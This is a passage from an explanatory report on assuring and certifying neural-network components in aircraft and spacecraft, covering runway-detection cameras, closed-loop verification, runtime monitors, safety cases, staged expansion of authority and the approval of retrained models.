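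Evaluating only the finished model would not work either. Measured precision means little if the labels are wrong, and measured error means little if the test set overlaps with the training set or leaves out icing. The model's score does not reveal these problems, and some of them improve it. EASA (2026) makes the related point, in a paper for aviation authorities, that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. At least four of the FAA's six characteristics depend on data that can be trusted only if the development process is sound.

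The two sides also disagree less than the criticism suggests, since EASA's process already includes tests of performance, stability and robustness on the finished model. They disagree mainly over how much the process evidence should count when tests and proofs leave a gap, as they do for deep networks.

The gap is smaller for less critical components. If one independent test counts as roughly one flight hour, 300,000 tests without a failure would support the ceiling for a major failure, the class that corresponds to DAL C. The ceiling for a catastrophic failure would take 3 billion. Engineers can therefore hope to measure much of what they need to know up to DAL C, but for more critical components they would have to rely increasingly on a process without a track record.

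In a NASA presentation, Neogi (2023) recommends starting with simple applications that are not critical to safety. The next step would be functions with clear requirements, a way to check the output and a way to intervene if it is wrong. The transcriber would be a reasonable candidate for the second step, because the pilot also hears the instruction and can ask the controller to repeat it.

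## How can a camera system that finds the runway be assured?

EASA and Daedalean developed learning assurance on camera systems. Aviation Week reports that their first project used a system that guides an aircraft to a runway, and the second used one that detects other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the second project. The FAA then tried the W-shaped process on Daedalean's landing system, in a project that included flight tests. According to Daedalean, the FAA wanted to know whether the process could satisfy its intent for future certification policy, and whether a camera could back up other navigation systems.

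A runway detector is harder to assure than the collision avoidance networks because its input is an image. An ACAS Xu network receives five numbers whose meanings engineers know, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers that mean little individually.

### The missing requirement

The requirement for the aircraft is easy to state. TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing neural network that estimates an aircraft's position from a camera image so that a controller can steer along the centreline. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

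The difficulty starts when engineers derive a requirement for a network, such as "for every image that shows a runway, locate its four corners to within two pixels". The two-pixel tolerance is exact, but engineers cannot define "every image that shows a runway", because nobody has a formula over pixel values that separates runways from taxiways and straight roads in every light and season. If such a formula existed, the aircraft could use it instead of the network.

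A verifier therefore has no complete set of inputs to check. It can still prove robustness around single photographs, but Bloomfield and Rushby object that engineers need accuracy. Kouvaros and colleagues proved a Boeing image classifier robust to tiny changes around 20 images, but its overall error rate was 30%.

Testing is easier because a person can mark the runway's corners in a photograph, which gives each test a correct answer. But without a definition that covers all runway images, nobody can tell when the tests are complete.

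Collision avoidance does not have this problem because the correct advice can be listed in a table, while no such table exists for pictures of runways. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, worked with simplified versions of ACAS X, for which the original table of advice is a complete specification. They ran their networks on every entry and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and a small correction table supplied the rest, so the combined system was right at every point on the grid.

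### From pixels to metres

Engineers can instead define the ODD in physical terms, as *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) does for a public set of runway images. The aircraft must be between 280 and 6,000 metres from the start of the runway, within 3° of the centreline and on a descent path of 1.8° to 5.2°. The ODD also limits the aircraft's pitch, roll and yaw, and requires good weather and striped threshold markings.

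One such system, based on Daedalean's design, has three stages. One network finds the runway and crops the image around it, and a second locates features such as the runway's corners. The third stage uses ordinary geometry to calculate where the aircraft must be for those features to appear where they do in the image. An error budget divides the permitted position error among the stages, and the geometry determines how many pixels of error each stage can have.

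Suppose a runway is W metres wide and the aircraft is d metres away. In the image, the runway's width in pixels is

w = fW/d,

where f depends on the camera. The LARD images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60°, which makes f about 887. If the system judges distance from the width alone, a one-pixel error in w changes the estimated distance by about d²/(fW). For a runway 45 metres wide, this gives:

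| Distance (metres) | Width in image (pixels) | Distance error per pixel (metres) | Sideways error per pixel (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 7 | 900 | 6.8 |
| 3,000 | 13 | 225 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 25 | 1.1 |
| 280 | 143 | 2 | 0.3 |

A real system fits all four corners together, so its errors will differ from these. But Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that errors of more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight. Their network's median error on test images was 1.9 pixels, but its mean error was 4.4 because it did much worse on a minority of images, such as those where something hid part of the runway.

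The budget must also cover errors that arise outside the network. If the camera is misaligned by a tenth of a degree, the whole image shifts by about 1.5 pixels. The geometry also relies on stored coordinates for the runway corners. Bougacha and colleagues found that the coordinates in an open database were usually wrong by a few metres, and sometimes by more where an airport had repainted its markings. They had to correct them separately for each source of images.

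### What the images cover

The LARD 2.0 data set has about 110,000 synthetic images of runways at 260 airports, from three map services and two flight simulators. Bougacha and colleagues reserved about half of the airports for testing, so that a network could not score well by memorizing the runways in its training images.

The number of images overstates the evidence, as did the thousands of recordings of the same 100 controllers used to test the transcriber. If a network fails mainly at airports with unusual surroundings, the test set contains only about 130 independent samples, one per airport. Even if the network worked at all of them, the zero-failure bound would show only that it fails at fewer than about 2.3% of similar airports. Every image shows good weather, so the test set has in effect one sample of weather conditions.

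The source of the training images also matters. A network trained only on images from the X-Plane flight simulator did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources. The network trained on all five sources performed best on average. This is a good reason to mix sources, but the result does not show how well the network would work with a real camera.

In another test, a network trained only on runways inside the ODD detected more than half of those just outside it. This could help an aircraft that drifts slightly off its approach. It also means that a detection is not evidence that the aircraft is inside the ODD, so the system has to check that separately.

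### Replacing the camera with a table of errors

An occasional wrong estimate may be harmless, because the next image lets the aircraft correct its course. Engineers have to analyse the closed loop to find out, but a verifier cannot calculate every image the camera might take along the way. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the camera and the network in its model with a table of measured errors.

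They studied TaxiNet, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. On 11,108 images from Boeing, its average errors were 1.2 metres and 7.9°. The team sorted the headings into three classes and counted how often the network confused them:

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
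| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers position. At each step, the model draws an estimate at random from the row for the aircraft's true state, the controller steers by that estimate, and the aircraft moves. When the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight, the chance that both estimates are right is only 57%. A program called a probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of every sequence in which the aircraft strays more than eight metres from the centreline or turns more than 35° away from it.

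This model stays small however large the network is, so the method would work even for a network with billions of parameters. The method assumes that the images are independent samples of the conditions in service, and that those conditions do not change. The zero in the table means that the network never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, which shows only that the error rate is below about 0.14%.

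### Ten wrong frames in a row

Independence is the most dangerous of these assumptions, as it was for the pitch correction. Suppose a landing system is wrong in one frame out of 100, and the aircraft is in danger only after ten wrong frames in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that any given ten frames are all wrong is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰,

which is far below any limit in aviation. Now suppose that all the errors come from fog, which affects one approach in 100 and makes every frame wrong. The system is still wrong in one frame out of 100, but the chance of ten wrong frames in a row is also one in 100.

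Weaker dependence between frames is almost as harmful. If the chance of a wrong frame is 0.01 and each wrong frame is followed by another 90% of the time, the chance of ten in a row is 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about one in 260. At 30 frames per second, ten frames take a third of a second, during which the light and weather hardly change.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, measured this effect in TaxiNet. They divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and made a separate error table for each. The network classified the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. The team then calculated the chance that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline within 40 steps. They assumed at least a 90% chance that it began on the line and pointing straight, and took the worst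 case that this allowed:

| Lighting | Chance of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Chosen at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row gives the figure engineers would get from a single table for all the images. It is ten times the true figure for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for darkness. An operator who saw only that figure would not know that taxiing in good light could avoid most of the danger.

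Separate tables for bright and dark images account for only one shared cause of error. Within each table, the model still treats errors as independent, although worn paint or a wet surface could affect every frame in the same way. The aircraft's position can also make an error persist. In many simulations in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024), a taxiing system followed an imaginary line more than five metres to one side of the real centreline.

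### Proofs that allow for correlated errors

Engineers can avoid assuming independence by placing a limit on every error. Suppose the aircraft is y metres from the centreline, the network's estimate is wrong by e, and the controller removes half of the estimated distance at each step. The new distance is

y − ½(y + e) = ½y − ½e.

If neither y nor e is larger than r, the new distance is at most ½r + ½r = r. An aircraft that starts within 1.5 metres of the centreline will therefore stay within that distance as long as every estimate is accurate to within 1.5 metres. This holds whether the errors are independent or all in the same direction.

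Researchers call such a limit a perception contract. It gives the network a requirement in metres instead of pixels, and engineers can derive it from what the aircraft must do. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the limit may vary with the aircraft's position and surroundings. One study of automated landing used contracts to find ranges of lighting and sun angle in which the system was safe. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a related method that starts by allowing the network to be wrong in any way, then works out how the network must behave to keep the aircraft safe.

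The proof still depends on the network meeting the contract, and engineers can check this only on images for which they know the aircraft's true position. With an average error of 1.2 metres, TaxiNet would probably often break a limit of 1.5 metres. A looser contract would be easier to meet but might not keep the aircraft safe.

Mitra and colleagues survey several other ways to include a camera in closed-loop verification. Each replaces the camera with something easier to analyse, and each needs its own assumption:

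| Method | What replaces the camera | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Error table | Measured frequencies of each wrong estimate | Errors in service are independent and as frequent as in the test images |
| Perception contract | Any estimate within a stated limit | The network stays within that limit in service |
| Camera geometry | Equations that draw the scene from any position | The real scene looks like the drawing |
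| Image generator | A second network that draws images | It can draw every image the camera might take |
| Sampling | Many simulated runs | The runs have the same mix of conditions as service |

The geometric method gives the most direct proof because the verifier analyses the network itself, but the scenes have to be very simple. In one study, the largest scenes had up to 800 triangle edges and took about an hour to analyse.

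Sampling can handle more realistic scenes, but the results depend on which disturbances are tested. *SAVER* (2024) tested TaxiNet on a simulated Cessna that started five metres from the centreline and taxied for 100 metres. The aircraft had to finish within one metre of the line with at least 90% probability, and it failed when random noise was added to every pixel. The failure is a useful warning, but a pass would have shown little about fog or glare, which change large parts of an image together.

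Conformal prediction produces a statistical version of a contract. Engineers run the network on 1,000 labelled images, sort the errors by size and take the 951st smallest as the limit. The error on a new image will then be within the limit with at least 95% probability, if the image comes from the same conditions. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) combines this with a filter that permits an action only if it would be safe for every position within the limit, and tests the combination on a taxiing task with images from a small robot. But the 95% is an average over all conditions, so the error could still exceed the limit in every frame on a dark day.

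### Detecting a wrong estimate in flight

A perception contract cannot serve directly as a monitor, because measuring the error would require the aircraft's true position. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts a check from GPS receivers, which compare signals from more satellites than they need. The four runway corners give eight image coordinates, two more than the six needed to determine the aircraft's position and orientation. The software finds the position and orientation that best fit the corners the network detected, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and compares the two sets of corners. It raises an alarm if the mismatch is too large for the network's reported uncertainty.

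The researchers had seen the network place the far end of a runway 184 metres too close, so they introduced the same error into all their validation images. The resulting mismatch scores were clearly separate from the normal ones.

With two spare coordinates, and if the reported uncertainties are correct, the chance that the score exceeds a threshold t in a normal frame is

exp(−t/2).

A threshold of 27.6 gives one false alarm in a million frames. An approach from 6,000 to 280 metres at 70 metres per second takes about 82 seconds, or 2,450 frames at 30 per second. If the frames are independent, about one approach in 400 will have a false alarm, which may be acceptable because the aircraft can climb away and try again. But the network's reported uncertainties were about 20% too small. With the same threshold, that would raise the share of approaches with a false alarm to about 15%.

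More seriously, the researchers point out that the check cannot detect a fault if all the corner errors are perfectly correlated. If the network moves the corners together in a way that matches another possible position, the fit is perfect and the score is zero. This could happen at an airport with two parallel runways of the same size. A network that accurately locates the corners of the wrong runway will pass the check, even though the aircraft is lined up to land in the wrong place. About 64% of the LARD 2.0 images come from airports with parallel runways. In their 2026 study, Valentin and colleagues painted a small coloured square onto each of these images to tell the network which runway to find.

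Other monitors look for unfamiliar inputs, which is called out-of-distribution detection. The 2026 study broke the network's internal signals into 512 recurring features. It classed a feature as relevant to the task if it appeared about equally often in images from all four sources, and as stylistic if it was more common in some. About 82% of the weight in the network's final step fell on relevant features. This score is a poor guide to accuracy, because a version without pretraining scored 80% but had a much larger mean error of 7.4 pixels.

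The monitor checks whether enough of 34 chosen features are present. Given one image with a runway and one without, it scored the runway image higher 96% of the time. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor this good that rejects 1% of runway images would accept 44% of images without a runway. If it rejected 10% of runway images, it would still accept 12% of those without one. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers made the images without a runway by cropping it out. A real system must also handle a runway half hidden by fog, or a taxiway with similar edges and markings.

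Păsăreanu and colleagues tested a monitor for TaxiNet that uses rules about the network's internal signals to predict large errors. It rejected 17.9% of the images, and the share of correct headings rose from 70% overall to 76% among the images it accepted. According to their tables, it rejected 1,143 of the 3,333 images with a wrong heading (34%) and 11% of the images with a correct heading. For comparison, Boeing set its image classifier's thresholds to give a 20% false alarm rate when detecting unfamiliar objects.

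When the TaxiNet monitor rejects an image, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. If the rejections were independent, this would happen about three times in 100 million attempts. But if the monitor rejects an image because it is dark, the next nine will be dark too, so ten rejections in a row are more likely than that.

### Checking the camera against other sensors

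Engineers can also compare the camera's estimate with data from sensors that fail for different reasons. GPS would easily reveal a 184-metre error close to the runway. Six kilometres away, where one pixel can correspond to 900 metres, the comparison has to allow for much larger differences or it will raise constant false alarms. If the camera is the backup for GPS, this check is also unavailable when GPS fails, which is when the aircraft most needs the camera.

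Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation without outside signals, so they can detect a sudden jump in the camera's estimate. They are much less useful against an error that was there from the start. An aircraft following a path five metres to one side of the correct one moves just as it would on the correct path, so the camera and inertial measurements will agree. A radar altimeter can reveal a wrong height, but it cannot distinguish between parallel runways.

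Using the camera to check GPS is much easier to justify than landing by camera alone. Suppose GPS guidance is dangerously wrong on one approach in 100,000, and the camera misses the error one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, an undetected error occurs once in 10 million approaches. About 300 test approaches with deliberately false GPS data and no misses would support the camera's figure, if they represent the conditions in service. Independence is also a more reasonable assumption here, since fog does not affect GPS and jamming does not affect a camera. But both may rely on the same stored runway coordinates, and if those are wrong, the camera and GPS could indicate the same wrong place to land.

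## Can approval rest on a safety argument that grows with experience?

Each method of assuring a runway camera has gaps that others have to cover, so someone has to decide whether the combined evidence is enough. A safety case gives the reasons for that decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use and setting.

Approval based on safety cases could depart from the linear sequence in two ways. A manufacturer could argue that the evidence it chose for its system is sufficient, instead of completing a fixed list of objectives. It could also keep adding to the argument after the first approval, so that the aircraft gains authority as evidence accumulates.

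### A short safety case

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a hypothetical system that lines an aircraft up with the runway centreline after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings feed three perception systems, each with a neural network, and the flight management system compares their results. The FAA sponsored the study, but it is not FAA policy.

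A much simplified safety case for a system of this kind, with invented evidence, might contain:

- Claim: a wrong estimate from a network will not steer the aircraft off the runway.
- Argument: the flight computer compares the three estimates and hands control to the pilot if one differs from the others.
- Evidence: engineers fed in one wrong estimate in each of 3,000 simulated landings, and the computer caught it every time.
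- Doubt: reflections on a wet runway could mislead two or three networks in the same way.

The evidence does not address this doubt, because each test had only one wrong estimate. A doubt that would overturn the claim even if all the evidence is true is called a defeater. Engineers could respond by running all three networks on images of wet runways and counting how often they are wrong at the same time, or by adding a non-camera sensor. Otherwise, they would have to narrow the claim to dry runways.

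The study's own design has a similar weakness. It requires the flight management system to announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. Read literally, this rule gives no warning if two networks agree on the same wrong answer. Paul and colleagues offer the three-way comparison only as a simple illustration, but a reviewer of a real system would have to catch flaws like this.

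Real safety cases have many layers, in which each claim rests on smaller claims or directly on evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a stricter form called Assurance 2.0. Its arguments should be indefeasible, meaning that no remaining credible doubt would overturn them. Each step should rest on an established theory, and reviewers should argue against the case as well as for it. In the example, the step from 3,000 successes to a failure rate below 0.1% rests on the zero-failure bound. That bound assumes that the simulated landings represent real ones, which is another claim that needs evidence.

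Another advantage of a safety case over the usual DO-178C process, according to Brat, is that engineers have to state which risk a formal proof reduces. Under DO-178C, a manufacturer can get credit for a proof without connecting it to a specific risk, which can lead to misleading claims about safety.

### Three properties instead of 71 objectives

The FAA has looked for a more flexible alternative to its standards for about a decade. A working group that it set up condensed the existing objectives into three Overarching Properties:

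- Intent: the written description of the system's behaviour correctly and completely captures what people need from it, including what the safety assessment requires.
- Correctness: the finished system behaves as described under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the system that the description does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, stress that these ideas are not new. Intent corresponds roughly to validation, correctness to verification, and innocuity to the search for unintended code, which structural coverage supports. The difference is in how a manufacturer shows that it has achieved them. Under DO-178C, the manufacturer and the authority negotiate how to meet objectives that the standard sets. With the Overarching Properties, the manufacturer must also propose the objectives and justify them.

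The working group wanted to publish criteria for judging whether a system has the three properties. It gave up this plan after case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies in the approach, so authorities have to assess each argument on its merits. Holloway notes in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* that even the document defining the properties is not official guidance.

Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a neural network, because nobody can identify the parts that the requirements do not need. Paul and colleagues instead have engineers list every way the component could contribute to a hazard, including an ordinary wrong answer. Either the component or the equipment that receives its output must then deal with each item. They acknowledge that proving the list complete is hard, so an unforeseen emergency is still a problem, though the gap is now in the list of hazards instead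 of the requirements.

The method can at least yield a negative result. In an earlier study of a network that monitors a backup battery, researchers could establish innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because the data may not have been representative. The battery monitor was only a DAL D application. For the DAL A runway system, Paul and colleagues outline an argument but do not provide the evidence to complete it. Their open questions include how to quantify a network's failure probability and how to test whether its data are representative.

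Their proposal also keeps much of the existing process. It uses the Overarching Properties for the network, while the surrounding software and hardware can still follow DO-178C and DO-254.

### The Nimrod and the search for doubts

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot-air duct. The manufacturer had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod that should have identified the danger.

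Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors. He found that the work was undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Safety cases are prone to it because the people who write them know from the start which conclusion they have to reach.

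The Nimrod is a warning for safety cases that grow with experience. People gave too much weight to its thirty years of flying. Some of that record also came from a different configuration, because the Air Force had modified the aircraft over those years, including by adding equipment for refuelling in flight.

Supporters of safety cases reply that reviewers should search for defeaters instead of checking that the argument looks complete. Daw and Holloway want authorities to look for gaps and counterarguments, and they oppose automating the arguments before people understand what good reasoning about a new technology looks like. This is the right remedy for the bias, but it requires reviewers with enough expertise to find the important doubts, enough time to pursue them, and the power to withhold approval. The Nimrod programme had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that it had failed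 to do its job properly.

A fixed list also protects against bias, because it makes engineers consider things they would rather skip. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, combines a list with a safety case. It sets the topics that every safety case must address but lets manufacturers choose the form of the argument. The standard was written mainly for road vehicles, but UL includes lightweight uncrewed aircraft in its scope. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and design teams are expected to add items that suit their own system and ODD.

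According to UL Standards & Engagement, a proposed US law, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require makers of autonomous trucks to present a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that their vehicles are at least as safe as conventional ones.

### Who judges the return on assurance?

The AIAA task force wants the industry to consider the "return on assurance", the value it gets from each verification activity compared with the cost. It says that aerospace processes can demand excessive rigour without a clear gain in safety. It recommends pathfinder programmes, in which manufacturers and authorities agree on new criteria for a particular class of autonomous system. Manufacturers would also write a plan listing the main risks and how they will reduce each one, so that they spend the most effort on the most serious risks.

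The task force describes this as managing risk instead of trying to prove safety. This somewhat overstates the contrast, because civil rules already require more rigour where a failure would be more severe. The more distinctive proposal is to compare activities by what they achieve.

The cost of a test campaign per accident avoided depends on its chance of finding a fault. Suppose a campaign costs $2 million and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cause one accident during the fleet's life. It prevents 0.1 accidents on average, at a cost of $20 million per accident avoided. If the chance is only one in a thousand, the cost is $2 billion per accident avoided. The manufacturer cannot know beforehand which chance is closer to the truth.

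Past experience offers little help. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway observe that aviation software has a good safety record, but little is known about whether the standards for safety-critical software work, or even what "work" means. Nobody builds the same airliner both with and without DO-178C, and software-related accidents are too rare for a simple comparison between programmes.

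Faults are more common than accidents, so engineers could measure which tests, proofs or reviews find them. One way is to plant known faults in a system, though these may be easier to find than real ones. Another is to record how each real fault was found and how much effort that took. The second method would require different projects to keep comparable records. Vierlboeck, Oaida and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Unified Verification and Validation Activity Standard at JPL*, found that 24 projects at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used 511 different data fields to document verification and validation. The laboratory is now adopting a common format. It still requires engineers to verify every requirement explicitly.

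A manufacturer should not be the only judge of the return on verification, because it pays for that work while passengers and people on the ground bear much of the risk. Pathfinder programmes would give the authority a say in that judgement. A military operator is in a better position to judge for itself, since it pays for the aircraft and also suffers if the mission fails.

The task force also proposes managing operational risks through operating limits, not only through more rigorous design. Suppose an uncrewed cargo aircraft crashes once in 100,000 flight hours, and one crash in ten over a city kills someone. Over a city, it would have a fatal accident once in a million hours. If only one crash in 10,000 over the sea and empty land kills someone, restricting the aircraft to those areas reduces the rate to one in a billion hours without making the aircraft more reliable.

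This works only if the aircraft stays within the limit. If it strays over the city for a thousandth of its flying time, the fatal accident rate doubles. Engineers can guard against this with a geofence, a system that keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area and is much simpler to verify than the rest of the autonomy. But restricting where an aircraft flies does not make a crash acceptable when there are people aboard.

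Finally, the task force recommends borrowing the "minimum viable product" from software companies. A team would fly a simple version early, find out which assumptions were wrong, and revise it. The task force argues that requirements are never correct at the start of a programme, so this recommendation addresses the missing requirements of autonomous aircraft more directly than the others do. However, early flights are good at revealing common problems but not rare ones. A hundred hours of flying has a 63% chance of revealing a problem that occurs once in 100 hours on average, but only a 0.1% chance of revealing one that occurs once in 100,000.

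### Widening authority in stages

If an aircraft cannot accumulate enough evidence before entering service, its operator could start with a small fleet and expand it using a method called bootstrapping, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe. An assessor who is 95% confident that a system has no faults, and who then sees n hours without a failure, can expect about 10n more hours without one. Ten thousand failure-free hours of testing would therefore support 100,000 hours in the first year of service, when few aircraft are flying. Each failure-free year would then support a larger fleet in the next.

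The worst case consistent with the assessor's belief gives about a 3.6% chance of at least one failure in each tenfold step. Spread over the hours in that step, this is:

| Failure-free hours so far | Hours in the next step | Worst-case failure rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| About 100,000 | 1 million | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| About 1 million | 10 million | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| About 10 million | 100 million | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

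The first users may therefore face a risk per hour a thousand times higher than users in the fourth step. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of autonomous vehicles, has objected to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that early users face more risk, but consider this ethical if the risk is tolerable at every step. For aircraft, the higher early risk is a strong reason to make the first flights without passengers.

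The method also needs the initial 95% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby would get it from a thorough understanding of the design, but they consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning. Engineers usually know that a trained network makes some mistakes, so they can hardly be 95% sure that it has no faults. They could be that sure of a simple monitor, or of a whole aircraft whose other parts reliably catch the network's mistakes.

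A learned component can still gain authority in stages if each stage requires a failure rate that engineers can measure. Suppose the runway alignment system must steer off the runway no more than once in 100,000 landings, and a pilot fails to correct its mistakes one time in 100. With a pilot, the system can make one dangerous mistake in 1,000 landings and still meet that limit. Engineers could support that rate with 3,000 landings without a mistake. Without a pilot, the system would need 300,000 such landings, which a fleet that makes 1,000 landings a day could complete in ten months while pilots supervise. If the limit were one in a billion, the same fleet would need about 8,200 years.

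The operator must count every mistake, including those the pilot corrected, or the record will measure the pilot and the system together. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service that show whether the claims in a safety case still hold. One indicator might be the number of pilot corrections per 1,000 landings. If that number rose above one, the operator would have to withdraw the claim and perhaps some of the system's authority.

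### Testing in the air and in orbit

The US Air Force's X-62A, a modified F-16, shows how quickly a team can change an autonomous controller when a person can take over. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used it to test learned controllers in mock dogfights. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the teams flew it 21 times and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. They started with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose encounters with a crewed F-16, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard could switch off the AI, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

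This is good evidence that such testing can be done safely, but weak evidence about the controllers. Even 21 flights of the same software without a takeover would only show, with 95% confidence, that pilots need to intervene on fewer than about 13% of flights, and these flights did not all use the same software. The teams could change it so quickly because safety did not depend on the controller being right.

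Spacecraft usually have no safety pilot. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, describe a "trust gap" in which operators will not trust an autonomous system without more testing, and will not allow more testing because they do not trust it. To close this gap, Hobbs and colleagues propose making the tests gradually more realistic before launch.

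They tried this on a neural network that steers a small satellite. It had to keep a sensor within 30° of a target direction and at least 45° away from the Sun. Engineers trained the network by reinforcement learning, then tested it in four settings:

1. Thousands of tests in a simple simulation, including searches for failures.
2. A more detailed simulation of the actual satellite.
3. Ten tests with the network on the flight processor, connected to the simulation.
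4. Eight tests that added a copy of the satellite's attitude control board.

The last two settings tested the network in a closed loop. Traditional tests of spacecraft software often play back recorded data instead, which cannot show how one decision affects the next. The processor tests revealed that the software miscalculated its steering commands and sent them too often for the satellite to settle between turns.

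In orbit, the network kept the satellite's sensor away from the Sun by turning it aside as the Sun approached the target direction. After about 1,250 seconds, the network no longer met the 30° requirement. A monitor that estimates performance from the network's internal signals showed a decline from about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes earlier. That would often be enough time for a spacecraft to switch to another controller.

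The simulations closely matched the flight, but the team ran them afterwards from the satellite's actual starting position. The match shows that the simulator was accurate in this scenario, but not that engineers could have predicted the flight in advance. The paper leaves the results for runtime assurance, the satellite's last line of defence, to later work, so it does not show whether that system worked.

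In the outer Solar System, one spacecraft might have to do the work of a series of missions. Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, note that NASA learned about Mars over 22 missions, each building on earlier ones. Because a flight to Saturn's moons takes about ten years, the same approach there would take centuries. They propose spacecraft that begin with simple tasks, such as taking pictures from orbit, and move on to landing or drilling as they learn about their surroundings. Engineers would have to move away from fixed requirements, because nobody could write them all before launch.

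The OSIRIS-REx mission is a partial precedent. When the spacecraft reached the asteroid Bennu, the surface was much rockier than expected. The team judged the planned laser-based navigation too risky for touchdown and used an experimental camera-based method instead. But people on Earth had time to make that decision, and nobody was aboard.

### Approving a retrained model

Experience is most useful if engineers can use it to improve the system, but retraining a network on new data may change any of its behaviour. Much of the evidence in the safety case then needs another look:

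| Evidence | After retraining for the same task |
|---|---|
| Hazard assessment and system requirements | Still valid if the ODD and the rest of the aircraft stay the same |
| Checks of the original training data | Still valid, but engineers must check the new data |
| Tests and proofs of the network | Engineers must repeat them |
| Tests of the network on flight hardware | Engineers must repeat them |
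| Verification of an independent monitor | Still valid, but the new model may need the monitor more often |
| Flight experience | Useful only to the extent that the new model is no worse than the old |

A safety case helps here because it records which claims depend on which evidence. Automated tests and proofs may take only hours to repeat, but flight experience takes much longer to replace, and replacing it may be impossible for a frequently updated model.

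Comparing average scores is not enough to show that a new model is no worse. Suppose the old model fails on 10 of 10,000 test landings and the new one fails on 8, but the old model handled 5 of those 8 correctly. The new model is better on average, but if all five landings are at one airport, an airline based there may be worse off.

Retraining also makes the test data less reliable, as repeated testing does during development. Paul and colleagues want developers and the people who check the finished model to use separate data, but frequent updates would still require new test data regularly.

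An authority could save time by approving a plan for changes in advance. The plan for the runway system might allow engineers to retrain the network on new images, but not to change its design, task or ODD. It would set the tests that each version must pass, including a limit on new failures, and the conditions for returning to the old version. The first aircraft to receive a new version could run it in the background for a few weeks while the old one steered. American medical regulators already accept such plans for devices that use AI.

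Approving a plan for updates in advance carries a risk that grows with each update. If each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that the agreed tests miss, 60 monthly updates have a 45% chance of introducing at least one. The authority would therefore need to review the plan itself periodically, using evidence from service.

Hobbs and colleagues expect spacecraft operators to continue at first with models that stay fixed after launch, then to retrain models on the ground and send up periodic updates, and perhaps eventually to train them in orbit. They say no concrete verification steps yet exist for any of these phases. Training in orbit would leave the least time for testing, so safety would depend heavily on monitors and runtime assurance.

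### Learning from other people's failures

Airlines and manufacturers already learn from incidents that cause no harm. They report incidents promptly, and investigators look into them. The FAA can then order repairs or, in extreme cases, ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults substantially improves long-term safety, even if aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

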